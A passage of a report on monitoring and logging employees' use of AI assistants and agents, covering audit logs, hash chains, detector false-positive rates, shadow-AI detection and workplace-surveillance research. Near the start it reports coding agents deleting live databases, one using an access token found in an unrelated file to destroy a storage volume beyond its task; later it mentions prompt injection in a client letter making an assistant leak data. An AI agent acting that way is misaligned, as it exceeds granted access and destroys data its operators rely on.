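Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent only plans. Separating the databases protects customers even if nobody finds out why the agent ignored Lemkin's instructions.

The following April, another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the company that hosted the data, a single command that deleted the volume in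 nine seconds.

Crane and Railway published the same command, which identifies the action and the storage volume. They also agreed that the token gave access to far more than the task required. Abdelwahab explained in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company's system had treated the request like any other authenticated command. The published command does not show whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent sent it. A hosting company's log can therefore prove that a deletion took place, but the customer needs its own records to prove that an agent was responsible.

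The command also does not show why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens and had given no warning when PocketOS created this one to manage web addresses. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process did not make it obvious which to choose. Deciding between their accounts would require knowing what PocketOS's staff saw on the screen when they created the token.

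When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." It added that it had not read Railway's documentation and had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The agent generated this explanation, which Crane called a confession, after the event and in answer to a question, so it is not a record of what led to the deletion. A complete log of tool calls could be used to check parts of it, such as whether the agent had opened the documentation, but could not confirm that the agent had "guessed".

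Crane wrote his account when he feared that three months of data were permanently lost. Railway later recovered the database and added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested this way, as it already had for deletions made on its website.

### Making later changes visible with a hash chain

Suppose the handler's company has disciplined her for the change to Lang's record, and an administrator wants to delete the evidence in line 2 that the agent had excessive permissions. A hash chain is one way to make such an edit visible.

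A hash function, written H, turns text of any length into a short code. Changing even one letter of the text produces a different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. For each new entry, the logging program calculates

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

where h(i−1) is the code for the previous entry. The program starts the chain with an agreed value, h(0). In the handler's log, it would combine h(0) with line 1 to get h(1), then combine h(1) with line 2 to get h(2), and continue to h(7). Each code therefore depends on every line before it.

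If the administrator edits line 2, the recalculated h(2) no longer matches the stored one. If he replaces the stored code, h(3) no longer matches either, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate all the codes in moments, so the company should regularly send the latest one to someone he has no power over, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor has the original h(7), the recalculated h(7) will not match it. Entries added since the auditor last received a code lack this protection. Hash chains also make it harder to delete old entries on schedule, because removing one breaks the chain unless the designers have planned for it.

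An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the program wrote them, but not that they were true or complete. If the logging program never recorded line 6, it would calculate the next code from line 5 and the effect, and every check would still pass.

Numbering the log entries helps a little, since a jump from 5 to 7 suggests that one is missing. But Cowork restarts its count when an interrupted session resumes, so Anthropic warns that a later event can have a lower or repeated number. An action that the logging program misses also leaves no gap, because it never gets a number. Comparing records from separate systems is a better check. If the claims database lists a change by the agent at 14:02:27 and the agent's log has no matching tool call, the log is incomplete.

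### Gaps in audit records

In August 2025, Microsoft repaired a fault that had left some file details out of Copilot's audit records, according to *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025). The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) adds that Microsoft did not notify customers. Copilot may therefore have used a file that doesn't appear in records from before the repair, and a company that doesn't know about the fault could clear an employee who did look at a confidential file.

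Other gaps arise because logging tools don't cover everything an AI product does. In March 2026, Anthropic told customers that its audit logs, compliance interface and data exports did not include Cowork's activity, and advised them not to use Cowork for regulated work that needed an audit trail. Customers could still collect Cowork's events through OpenTelemetry, but Anthropic did not consider this a replacement for audit logs.

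Anthropic has since added Cowork and Claude Code to the compliance interface. The transcripts now include prompts, responses and tool activity. The coverage is still in beta and leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions run through other companies' cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Microsoft also says it does not log the use of Copilot Studio agents through some channels. A company with several agents may need to check each product, and each way of using it, before it can say its records are complete.

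### Whether agent logs are less intrusive than prompt logs

Employers can argue that an agent log intrudes less on staff than a log of their prompts because it describes what a machine did. An entry such as "Read file, success, 300 milliseconds" contains none of the personal details an employee might mention in a prompt, such as how she slept or what she thinks of her manager. If the log leaves out prompts, an investigator can trace many errors without seeing how she phrased her request or what else she asked that day. Some agents also run on a schedule, so much of their activity happens when no employee is at work.

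The employer can also check the agent first instead of the employee. According to the copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, Microsoft planned to release alerts worldwide in December 2026 for agents that exceed set thresholds of risky activity, and gave agents and users separate sections in Purview's insider-risk tool. The handler's company could respond to an alert about the claims agent by repairing the agent, without examining all of her work.

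However, the log of an AI agent that works for one person is also a detailed record of that person's day. Suppose the handler gives her agent its first task at 8:52 and connects the folder for Ward's claim. She gives it nothing to do between 11:40 and 13:15. At 15:10 she connects a folder called "Grievance", and she approves the last action at 17:48. Her manager could read this as a 95-minute lunch followed by an afternoon spent on a complaint. But she may have been on the phone with a client until 13:15, which the log would not show.

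Cowork's log includes email addresses and the paths of connected folders even when the company has turned off the capture of prompts and tool inputs. Error messages can also repeat part of a request. Anthropic suggests that companies filter out such details if they are a concern. It also describes how to break down usage and costs by user, which a manager could use to compare staff.

A prompt log also records times, but it may show only when the handler asked for something. An agent log adds the folders she connected, the programs the agent used for her and how quickly she approved its actions. Those details reveal little about someone who uses an agent twice a week, and a log without text is probably less intrusive than a record of everything she types. But if she works through an agent all day, the log can show her employer when she was working, on what and how carefully she checked each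 step.

The argument for agent logs also becomes much weaker once the company turns on logging of the text it needs to trace errors. If the handler asks an agent to email her manager about the way he corrects her, the log stores the email as the tool's input, including any drafts she decided not to send.

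## How logs are searched for misuse and data leaks

The claims handler's company cannot read 200,000 prompts a day, so it has software pick out the few that a person should look at. How much data the software needs depends on what the company is looking for.

### What employers search for

Careless disclosure means giving an AI system data it should not have, without intending harm. If the handler attaches a client's medical report to a prompt, metadata may be enough to find the disclosure, because the record can include the file's name and sensitivity label. If she types the diagnosis, it appears only in the prompt's text. AI systems can also disclose data in their answers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an HR assistant that can read the whole employee database and, when someone asks about benefits, includes the chief executive's home address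 in its reply. The paper gives priority to cases where a scanner recognised sensitive data but the system did not remove it.

Deliberate theft is easier to detect in metadata than in text. An employee who wants to take the client list to a competitor has to open or copy many files, and may do so late at night or just before leaving the job. The text becomes useful later, when an investigator has to determine whether the employee was stealing the files or using them for legitimate work, such as preparing the annual report.

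The data needed to detect prohibited use depends on the rule. If the company bans a chatbot altogether, a record that someone opened it is enough. But if the company allows the chatbot and forbids staff to let it decide claims, the search software needs the text of the prompts, because "summarise this claim" and "decide this claim" look the same in a metadata log.

The company may also look for prompt injections, such as hidden text in a client's letter that tells the assistant to include other clients' details in its reply. Copilot's audit record can flag such a file, so metadata can alert the company to a possible attack. But an investigator needs the letter to see what the attacker wanted and the assistant's response to see whether the attack worked.

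### How the software decides

The oldest method is pattern matching, which looks for text with a known format. To find payment card numbers, the software looks for strings of digits of the right length and tests each one with a checksum, a short calculation that every valid card number passes. About one in ten random numbers passes too, so the software may also require a word like "card" or "expires" nearby. Pattern matching is fast, and a reviewer can see why it raised an alert. But it would miss a description like "the baker in Mill Lane with the heart condition", which might identify a client just as well as a number.

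Developers train a classifier on thousands of texts that people have labelled sensitive or harmless, and it learns which wording goes with each label. It then scores every new prompt and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless prompts. *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for checking workplace prompts, includes a model that judges names by the words around them, so it can recognise internal project names and customer references that have no fixed format.

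An AI model can also check the conversation against the company's policy, written in ordinary language, and return a verdict, often with a reason. This is the most promising way to tell a request to summarise from a request to decide, but it costs more than a pattern search and requires another AI system to process everything the handler types.

Software can also compare employees with their own past behaviour, which needs only metadata. It records how many files the handler normally opens, at what times and from which device, and looks for unusual days. If she usually opens 12 client files a day and suddenly opens 300, it raises an alert. She may be stealing data or may have taken over a sick colleague's clients. This method requires the employer to keep a history of everyone's behaviour, including that of the large majority who never do anything wrong.

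### Microsoft's "Risky AI usage" policy

Microsoft combines several of these methods in Purview's insider-risk tool, which gives users risk scores based on their activity. An administrator starts from a template called "Risky AI usage", chooses which employees it covers and selects at least one type of web browsing to watch. The company must also install a Microsoft extension in Edge or Chrome on those employees' devices.

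According to Microsoft, the policy then looks for visits to generative AI websites and for sensitive information in prompts and responses in its Copilot products and agents. Microsoft's notice to administrators, which gave August 2025 as the planned date for general release, also lists ChatGPT Enterprise, prompts with "risky intent", and responses drawn from sensitive files. A reviewer who opens an alert sees the prompt and response together, with the sensitive information they contain. Microsoft replaces users' names with codes by default.

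The company can also give the tool a feed from the HR department that shows who is leaving, and a policy that detects inappropriate content in messages. With the HR feed, the tool can link a large upload to a resignation, which a prompt scanner could not do.

Other templates in the same tool use HR data more aggressively. "Data leaks by risky users" can start scoring someone after a poor performance review, a change in job level, or a message that seems threatening, harassing or discriminatory. If the handler's manager, with whom she is in conflict, gives her a bad review, the company may start examining her downloads. Employees under stress may well be more likely to take data, but most people with a bad review don't steal anything.

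### Why most alerts can be wrong

Misuse is probably rare, and this makes even a good detector unreliable. The share of alerts that are correct is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of prompts that are misuse, d is the share of misuse that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 prompts is misuse, or 20 of the company's 200,000 prompts a day. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 18. If it also flags 1% of the 199,980 harmless prompts, it produces about 2,000 false alerts, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts point to real misuse.

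| Misuse caught | Harmless prompts flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Catching every case of misuse would barely raise the share of alerts that are right, while cutting false alerts to a tenth would make each alert about nine times as likely to be right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same point for content moderation and shows how false positives inflate statistics. Someone who counted the alerts in the first row would conclude that about 1% of prompts were misuse, 100 times the true figure. A company that has measured its false-positive rate can correct the total, but it still can't tell which alerts are real. The paper also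 reports that its false positives usually came close to breaking the rules. Some false alerts about prompts may be borderline too, such as one about a client file from which an employee removed the name but not the address.

The result depends heavily on the assumed figure of 1 in 10,000. If the company's rules were so broad that 1 prompt in 100 broke them, almost half of the alerts from the detector in the first row would be correct. A detector that is nearly useless for finding the rare thief may therefore still give a company useful alerts about everyday carelessness.

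If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, the 2,018 alerts in the first row would take 21 people working full time. They would see about 111 false alerts for every real one, and would probably start closing alerts without reading them carefully. The company could require a second, independent check before anyone sees an alert. If that check passed 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 16 true and 20 false alerts would remain. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

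An employee who sends 5,000 harmless prompts a year would trigger about 50 false alerts at a 1% false-positive rate, and five at 0.1%. The claims handler would probably trigger more than her share, because she writes about injuries and payments all day. Each alert gives a stranger a reason to open her conversations, where he may also find the question about her manager. Someone who later looks at her record could mistake 50 false alerts for a pattern. It would be fairer to compare her with other claims handlers than with the company average.

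### How detectors perform in tests

Published scores can hide this problem. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested scanners for attacks on AI systems and warned about the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are right. A scanner tuned for F1 alone could score 95.6% while flagging every harmless sample. Attacks apparently outnumbered harmless samples by 11 to 1 in the test data, so a scanner that flagged everything would be right 11 times out of 12. The same scanner would be useless in an office, where the vast majority of prompts are harmless.

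Leak detectors can differ widely even on the same test. *PRISM* (2026) examined leaks of secrets in systems where several AI agents work together. Common scanners and an AI model acting as a judge each caught fewer than 10% of the leaks. One trained classifier caught 52% but let only 38% of harmless tasks through unchanged. The paper's proposed method caught the most, 71%, with no leaks observed in the final results, but it still altered about one in ten harmless tasks.

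A company that searches only the AI output its employees see could miss many leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of AI agents on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. The leak rate was 68.8% for the agents' messages to each other and 27.2% for their final answers. Checking only the final answers would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

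Researchers often use CERT, a collection of simulated employee records, to test methods that look for unusual behaviour. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reported that its detector caught 96.8% of the threats in one version of the data, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. It also reported that 96% of the detector's alerts were correct, which implies that roughly half of the test cases were malicious. If the false-positive rate were the same at a real company, a single check of 10,000 honest employees would flag about 480 of them.

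*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used the same version of CERT but kept threats rare. Of 76,622 records, each covering one person's activity on one day, 966 were malicious. Requiring more evidence before raising an alert cut false alerts from about 80 a day to 6. In the most precise setup, which used only email, 22.5% of the flagged days were malicious. Another setup gave a false alert less than once every two days but found almost none of the threats. A real company might get worse results, because more than 1% of the days in the data were malicious.

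### When the victim looks like the suspect

In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten AI models as investigators in a simulated company. The models read 51 days of records, including sign-ins, file activity and chat messages, and 96.4% of the entries were unrelated to any threat. The simulation program kept a hidden list of who had done what, so Flynt could check every verdict.

On records from before any misconduct began, most of the models wrongly flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees, or 2.1%. One older model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39 of the 48, or 81.3%, yet did as well as most of the others in its final verdicts on the real threats. A buyer who looked only at those verdicts could choose a system that puts most of the staff under investigation.

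In the most troubling case, the attacker tricked an employee, Chris, by telephone, and soon afterwards someone signed in to his account from an unfamiliar device on a home network. All ten models connected the call with the sign-in, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, noticed that he had been working normally on his usual devices that day, so the unfamiliar session probably belonged to someone else. The handler could fall under the same suspicion if malicious instructions in a client's letter made her AI assistant leak data, because the log would list the leak under her account.

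Another simulated employee, Jordan, accidentally published a password. The main search passed a case on only if it found two separate warning signs, and Jordan's mistake left one, so Flynt added a separate scan for passwords. Requiring several signs reduces false alerts about theft but can miss an honest mistake that needs fixing quickly, so a company may need different rules for carelessness and theft.

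Flynt tested the models on one simulated company with three wrongdoers, so the exact percentages would probably differ in other settings. Newer models may also be better at recognising a victim. But eight models from several developers made the same mistake, so an employer should not discipline anyone on an AI model's verdict alone.

### Finding AI agents that nobody approved

A log inside the approved AI system cannot reveal an agent that an employee has installed on their own. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a program built to look for such agents on Windows computers. The detector is meant to run every hour. It checks which AI services a program is connected to and whether that program is also running commands on the computer. It also looks at installed software, settings and traces of past use, but does not read prompts or files.

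Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent, because ordinary software often does the same things. To test this, they ran 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs on one laptop, five times each. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same script as an agent but connected to a service unrelated to AI.

Their detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless programs. Two simple behavioural rules found nine and ten agents, but flagged four harmless programs, including all three twins. A search for known program names found none of the agents because they were custom scripts. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, their detector found 11 of the 12.

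They warn that these results overstate how well the detector works, because they had corrected it twice after it failed some of the same tests, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. The detector relies on a temporary list in Windows to work out which service a program is using, since many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites. Entries in that list expired within five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually come too late. When an agent connected only occasionally, the detector found it in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the same computer, and one that reached its AI model through an unknown intermediary.

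Nine harmless programs are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of harmless programs would still have about a 4% chance of flagging none of the nine. The test shows that identifying the AI service helps to separate agents from similar software, but it doesn't measure how many employees the detector would wrongly flag across a company. Canale and Soulis propose a trial in a real workforce as the next step.

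### Detected cases and vendors' statistics

In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025, while he was acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a review by the Department of Homeland Security, according to four officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

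The agency replied that Gottumukkala had last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under an authorised temporary exception. It said it still blocked ChatGPT for everyone without an exception. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* noted that this contradicted the officials' timeline. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala in February, asking for the documents, the terms of his permission and the findings of the review. He also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files.

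The alerts apparently worked, but they did not keep the documents off ChatGPT. They also could not show whether Gottumukkala had broken a rule. That depended on what the exception allowed, since permission to use a tool does not necessarily include permission to upload every document to it.

Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Such cases show that leaks happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because leaks that companies miss or settle quietly rarely become public.

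Much of the available data comes from companies that sell security products, including IBM. In IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered a breach, one in five had suffered one involving shadow AI. That figure doesn't apply to companies in general, because the study included only organisations that had been breached. In the same study, breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, but those organisations may also have had weaker security in other ways.

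*Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026), by the security vendor Harmonic Security, analysed 1.9 million minutes of AI use at a group of organisations, using the vendor's own browser monitoring. An AI model classified each conversation as business, personal or unclear, and labelled 64.5% of the activity on personal accounts as business use. This figure does not measure leaks, because business use can involve nothing secret, such as asking a chatbot to improve the wording of a public advertisement.

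Harmonic also found that 45.6% of the time people spent on personal matters was in accounts their employer provided. If that is typical, software that searches company accounts for leaked data will also process many conversations about employees' private lives.

### Blocking a prompt or finding it afterwards

*SafeGPT* argues for checking prompts before they leave the company, because nobody can reliably take back information once another company has it. An alert sent afterwards can still help the employer warn the people affected.

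The payment company PayPal has built such a check into the gateway that carries its traffic to AI models. For uses that involve sensitive data, pattern rules and a detection model inside PayPal's own network examine the prompt (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*). The gateway then blocks the prompt, removes the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes, depending on the policy for that use. When it uses substitutes, the AI provider sees a false name or number, and the gateway puts the real one back into the answer.

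Removing data can make the AI model's answer useless. If the handler asks whether a client is old enough for a policy and the gateway hides the date of birth, the model cannot work out the client's age. Replacing the date with an invented one keeps the right format but could produce a confident answer based on the wrong age. If the check breaks down, PayPal's gateway does not send the prompt, which protects the data but stops people's work until someone repairs the fault. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the check reduces exposure but may still let some sensitive data through.

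A blocking system with a 1% false positive rate would also stop about 2,000 harmless prompts a day at the handler's company. Canale and Soulis warn that blocking can push employees towards personal devices and other places the employer cannot see. Instead of blocking unapproved agents, their detector shows employees a notice that they must acknowledge, and repeats it at every scan until the agent is gone. Harmonic, which sells tools of this kind, suggests recording low-risk use, warning people who use personal accounts for work, restricting uploads of sensitive data, and escalating only when someone repeatedly ignores the warnings.

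Blocking also works poorly against theft spread over several days. In Flynt's simulation, the thief copied files, compressed them and moved them to online storage on different days, and no single step triggered the main search. A check that examines one prompt at a time and then discards it could not connect such steps, so an employer worried about theft needs to keep some records, though metadata is often enough.

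One advantage of warning employees before they send a prompt is that they can correct careless disclosures themselves. An employee knows whether the "client" in her prompt is real or invented for a training course, and she can delete a name in seconds without anyone opening a file on her. A false alert to a reviewer does more harm than a false warning to the employee, because it takes up the reviewer's time and puts her under suspicion. The company can therefore let the software warn employees on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before it alerts a reviewer.

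## What monitoring does to workers in general

Employees who never trigger an alert may still know that software checks what they type. Most research on how this knowledge affects people predates AI assistants and deals with electronic performance monitoring, such as timing telephone calls, counting keystrokes, filming staff or tracking their location. It gives employers some idea of what to expect from logging AI conversations, but few of the studies involved records that revealed as much of an employee's private thinking.

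### The average effects are small

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 233 results from 70 samples of people. One outcome it examined was counterproductive work behaviour, which means deliberately breaking an organisation's norms, for example by wasting its resources or humiliating a colleague.

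| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things don't tend to rise or fall together. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that monitoring could account for, which is about 1% for stress. If a company monitored 100 of its 200 employees and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 of the monitored employees were more stressed than the typical employee, compared with about 46 of the others.

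Siegel and colleagues argue that such small effects can still do serious harm, because many people are monitored for hours a day over many years. This assumes that the effect lasts or builds up, but people might instead get used to monitoring.

The effects also varied widely between studies. For stress, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.18, larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between −0.07 and 0.29. Monitoring may therefore be associated with much more stress in one workplace and slightly less in another.

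*Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) reviewed three decades of research and counted nine studies in which monitoring improved performance, four in which it made performance worse and seven that found no effect. Such a count gives small and large studies equal weight, which is one reason it can look more favourable than a meta-analysis. In seven of the reviewed studies, monitoring helped performance less, or harmed it, when the task was difficult. This may be relevant to logging AI use, because staff probably use AI assistants more often for difficult tasks than for easy ones.

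An early version of a second large meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. It found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance of a worker's main tasks. The final version, with 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Both versions found more stress among monitored workers. In the early version, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.19, and it was much the same whether the monitoring was continuous or occasional.

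### Why the averages do not settle the cause

Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring and stress had a correlation of 0.16 in studies of real workplaces and 0.00 in laboratory studies.

Laboratory studies are better at showing cause, because the researchers decide who is monitored, but their tasks are not much like a job. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, with no promotion at stake. In another, they folded paper aeroplanes. Siegel and colleagues reasonably conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect of monitoring.

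The workplace results could also exaggerate the effect of monitoring. Only three of the workplace studies were experiments, and many of the rest took place in call centres. Simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor, and it also tends to give people little control over what they do, which is stressful in itself. A call-centre worker might be just as unhappy if the employer stopped the monitoring and changed nothing else.

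The result on counterproductive behaviour has a similar weakness, because only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory. Monitoring might provoke people to break rules, but employers might also introduce monitoring because their staff were already breaking them.

Some of the larger differences in the meta-analysis are even harder to interpret. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the gap may mostly reflect the difference between laboratories and workplaces.

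Call-centre monitoring resembles AI logging in one respect, because employers often record what workers say as well as when they say it. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that call quality was better when employees were assessed more often. This is evidence for frequent review of work that has a clear standard. But a call-centre worker expects to be judged on the call. When the claims handler asks her AI assistant how to deal with her manager, she is still working out what she thinks, and there is no agreed measure of a good prompt.

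### Deterrence in restaurants

The best evidence that monitoring can work comes from American restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants, in five chains, that installed software to detect theft by waiters. In the most common trick, a waiter took a customer's payment for a drink, moved the drink to the bill of a new customer who had ordered the same thing, and kept the difference. The software looked for such transfers and sent managers a weekly report with the waiters' names.

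The restaurants installed the software at different times, depending on when the supplier's team could reach them, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting. They could also measure theft before installation, because the supplier ran its detection program on the old sales records. Managers never saw those results.

After installation, identifiable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, which was more than 100 times the fall in identifiable theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that the software may have stopped many thefts it didn't count, because it reported only those that had no innocent explanation. They also suggest that waiters who could no longer steal may have sold more food and drink to make up the money in tips. Tips rose by about 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8% of the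 bill, which suggests that service improved.

Replacing dishonest staff explained little of this. Most managers were reluctant to fire anyone, since training a new waiter is expensive and they would have had to replace much of their staff. Many seem to have simply told staff about the new system. The same people then stole less, as economists would expect when the risk of getting caught goes up. The later journal version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the improvement mainly to changed behaviour.

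An employer may not get the same results from an AI log. The restaurant software looked for a few specific tricks that left a clear trace in the sales records, and its designers preferred missing a theft to accusing an innocent waiter. A search of AI logs for client lists sent to an outside address could work similarly, but a search for misuse in general, with its many false alerts, is much less like the restaurant software. Waiters also had a quick, legal way to make up the lost income, whereas the claims handler gets the same salary whether or not she stops the behavior the company wants to deter.

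### Why monitored people may break more rules

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite of what happened in the restaurants. The researchers first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. Because a survey can't show which came first, the researchers then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were being electronically monitored. Both groups had a chance to cheat, and the employees who believed they were being monitored were more likely to do so.

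Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of personal responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for what they did. An employee may feel less need to catch her own mistakes if someone else is checking for them. If her AI use is logged, the claims handler might paste a medical report into the AI tool without looking for the client's name, assuming that the company's software would stop her if it mattered.

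Employees may also behave worse when monitored because they feel distrusted. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that employees can take monitoring as a sign that their employer does not trust them, and respond by making less effort. On this view, they take extra breaks and steal office supplies in return for the distrust. Siegel and colleagues favour this explanation for the link they found between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour.

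An employer's best response depends on which explanation is right. If people have stopped feeling responsible, the company could ask them to check their own prompts before sending them, but if they feel insulted, it would do better to monitor less or justify the monitoring. The experiment does not fully settle the question. Its participants had no long relationship with an employer and so had less reason to feel betrayed, which suggests that they felt less responsible. But monitored participants cheated less when the person running the study treated them respectfully and paid them what they had been promised, and fair treatment could plausibly help with either problem.

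Thiel and colleagues' article for managers does not give the size of the difference in cheating, so it is hard to compare with the 22% fall in restaurant theft. They accept the restaurant result, and suggest that monitoring deters people when it targets one kind of misconduct and leads to a quick response, but can backfire where the employer also has to rely on workers' consciences. Most office work requires that reliance. Thiel told Brink News that the research concerned workplace monitoring in general, so it cannot show whether an AI log would have a stronger or weaker effect than a camera.

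### Privacy to try things out

Bernstein (*The Transparency Paradox*, 2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see every production line across the open floor. Three Chinese-born students took jobs there without telling their fellow workers about the research. They found that workers had developed better ways of doing the job and hid them whenever a manager came near. Nobody had time for explanations, and a manager who saw a worker using an unofficial method was likely to blame it for whatever had gone wrong, even if it was the solution.

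Bernstein then ran an experiment. The original plan was to make the work more visible, but when the engineers put up a curtain between two lines, a worker said they could be much more productive if the whole line were closed off. So Bernstein had two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, work behind curtains for five months, while 28 other line-shifts carried on as before.

Before the curtains were hung, the lines chosen for the experiment produced 216 defect-free units an hour, slightly fewer than the others. Afterwards they averaged 240, while the other lines stayed at about 218. Estimates of how much the curtains raised output range from roughly 7% to 12%, depending on the statistical model. Workers attributed the improvement about equally to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out new ideas before showing them to managers, and avoiding interruptions.

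People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in a study. Bernstein could partly check for this, because the night shift believed the curtain was there for the day shift, and the night shift's output rose too. The experiment was still small, with only two lines behind curtains, so a group of workers who got along unusually well or a particularly good line leader could have affected the result more than in a larger trial.

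With the curtain up, the factory still measured each line's output and defects hour by hour. Workers behind the curtain could see each other better than before because they no longer had to hide what they were doing. They gained privacy from managers only in how they did the work. For the claims handler, a comparable arrangement would let her manager check the letter she sends to a client but not the five versions she tried with the assistant first.

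It is less clear that she would become more productive. Factory workers share a line and can learn a shortcut from the person beside them, but she uses the assistant alone. Her experiments could also be riskier. If a factory worker moves to another station for ten minutes, the phone still goes through quality control. If she gives an unapproved agent access to client records, the data may be gone before anyone checks the result.

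### Judgement by software

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) suggests that employers who try to reassure staff by saying that only a machine reads their messages may not succeed. Its four experiments compared people's reactions to monitoring and evaluation by an algorithm and by a human.

The first experiment asked 107 people to recall surveillance from their own lives. In the next two, 157 and 117 people had to generate ideas. In the last, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Participants under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy in three of the experiments and criticised the surveillance more in three. They also performed worse in both idea-generation tasks. In the first and last experiments, they reported a stronger intention to resist.

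The results on ideas are the most relevant to AI assistants, since people often use these tools to think of options or write a first draft. According to theories of work stress, demands do more harm when people have little control over how to meet them. Employees who disagree with a human supervisor can explain what they were trying to do, but an algorithm may seem to leave no room for that. This might be why participants felt less free, though the explanation would not apply to every kind of software.

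In all four experiments, the surveillance involved some evaluation of the person. A scanner that blocks card numbers does not judge how well the handler does her job, so she may mind it less than she would mind a colleague reading over her shoulder. A program that gives her a risk score is much closer to what Schlund and Zitek tested. The last experiment is also weak evidence of how many employees would really resist, because participants only reported their intentions in an imaginary call centre, and intentions are easier to report than to act on.

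### Whether an explanation helps

In the same call-centre experiment, people who were told that algorithmic surveillance was meant to help them develop felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist than people who were told that it would evaluate them.

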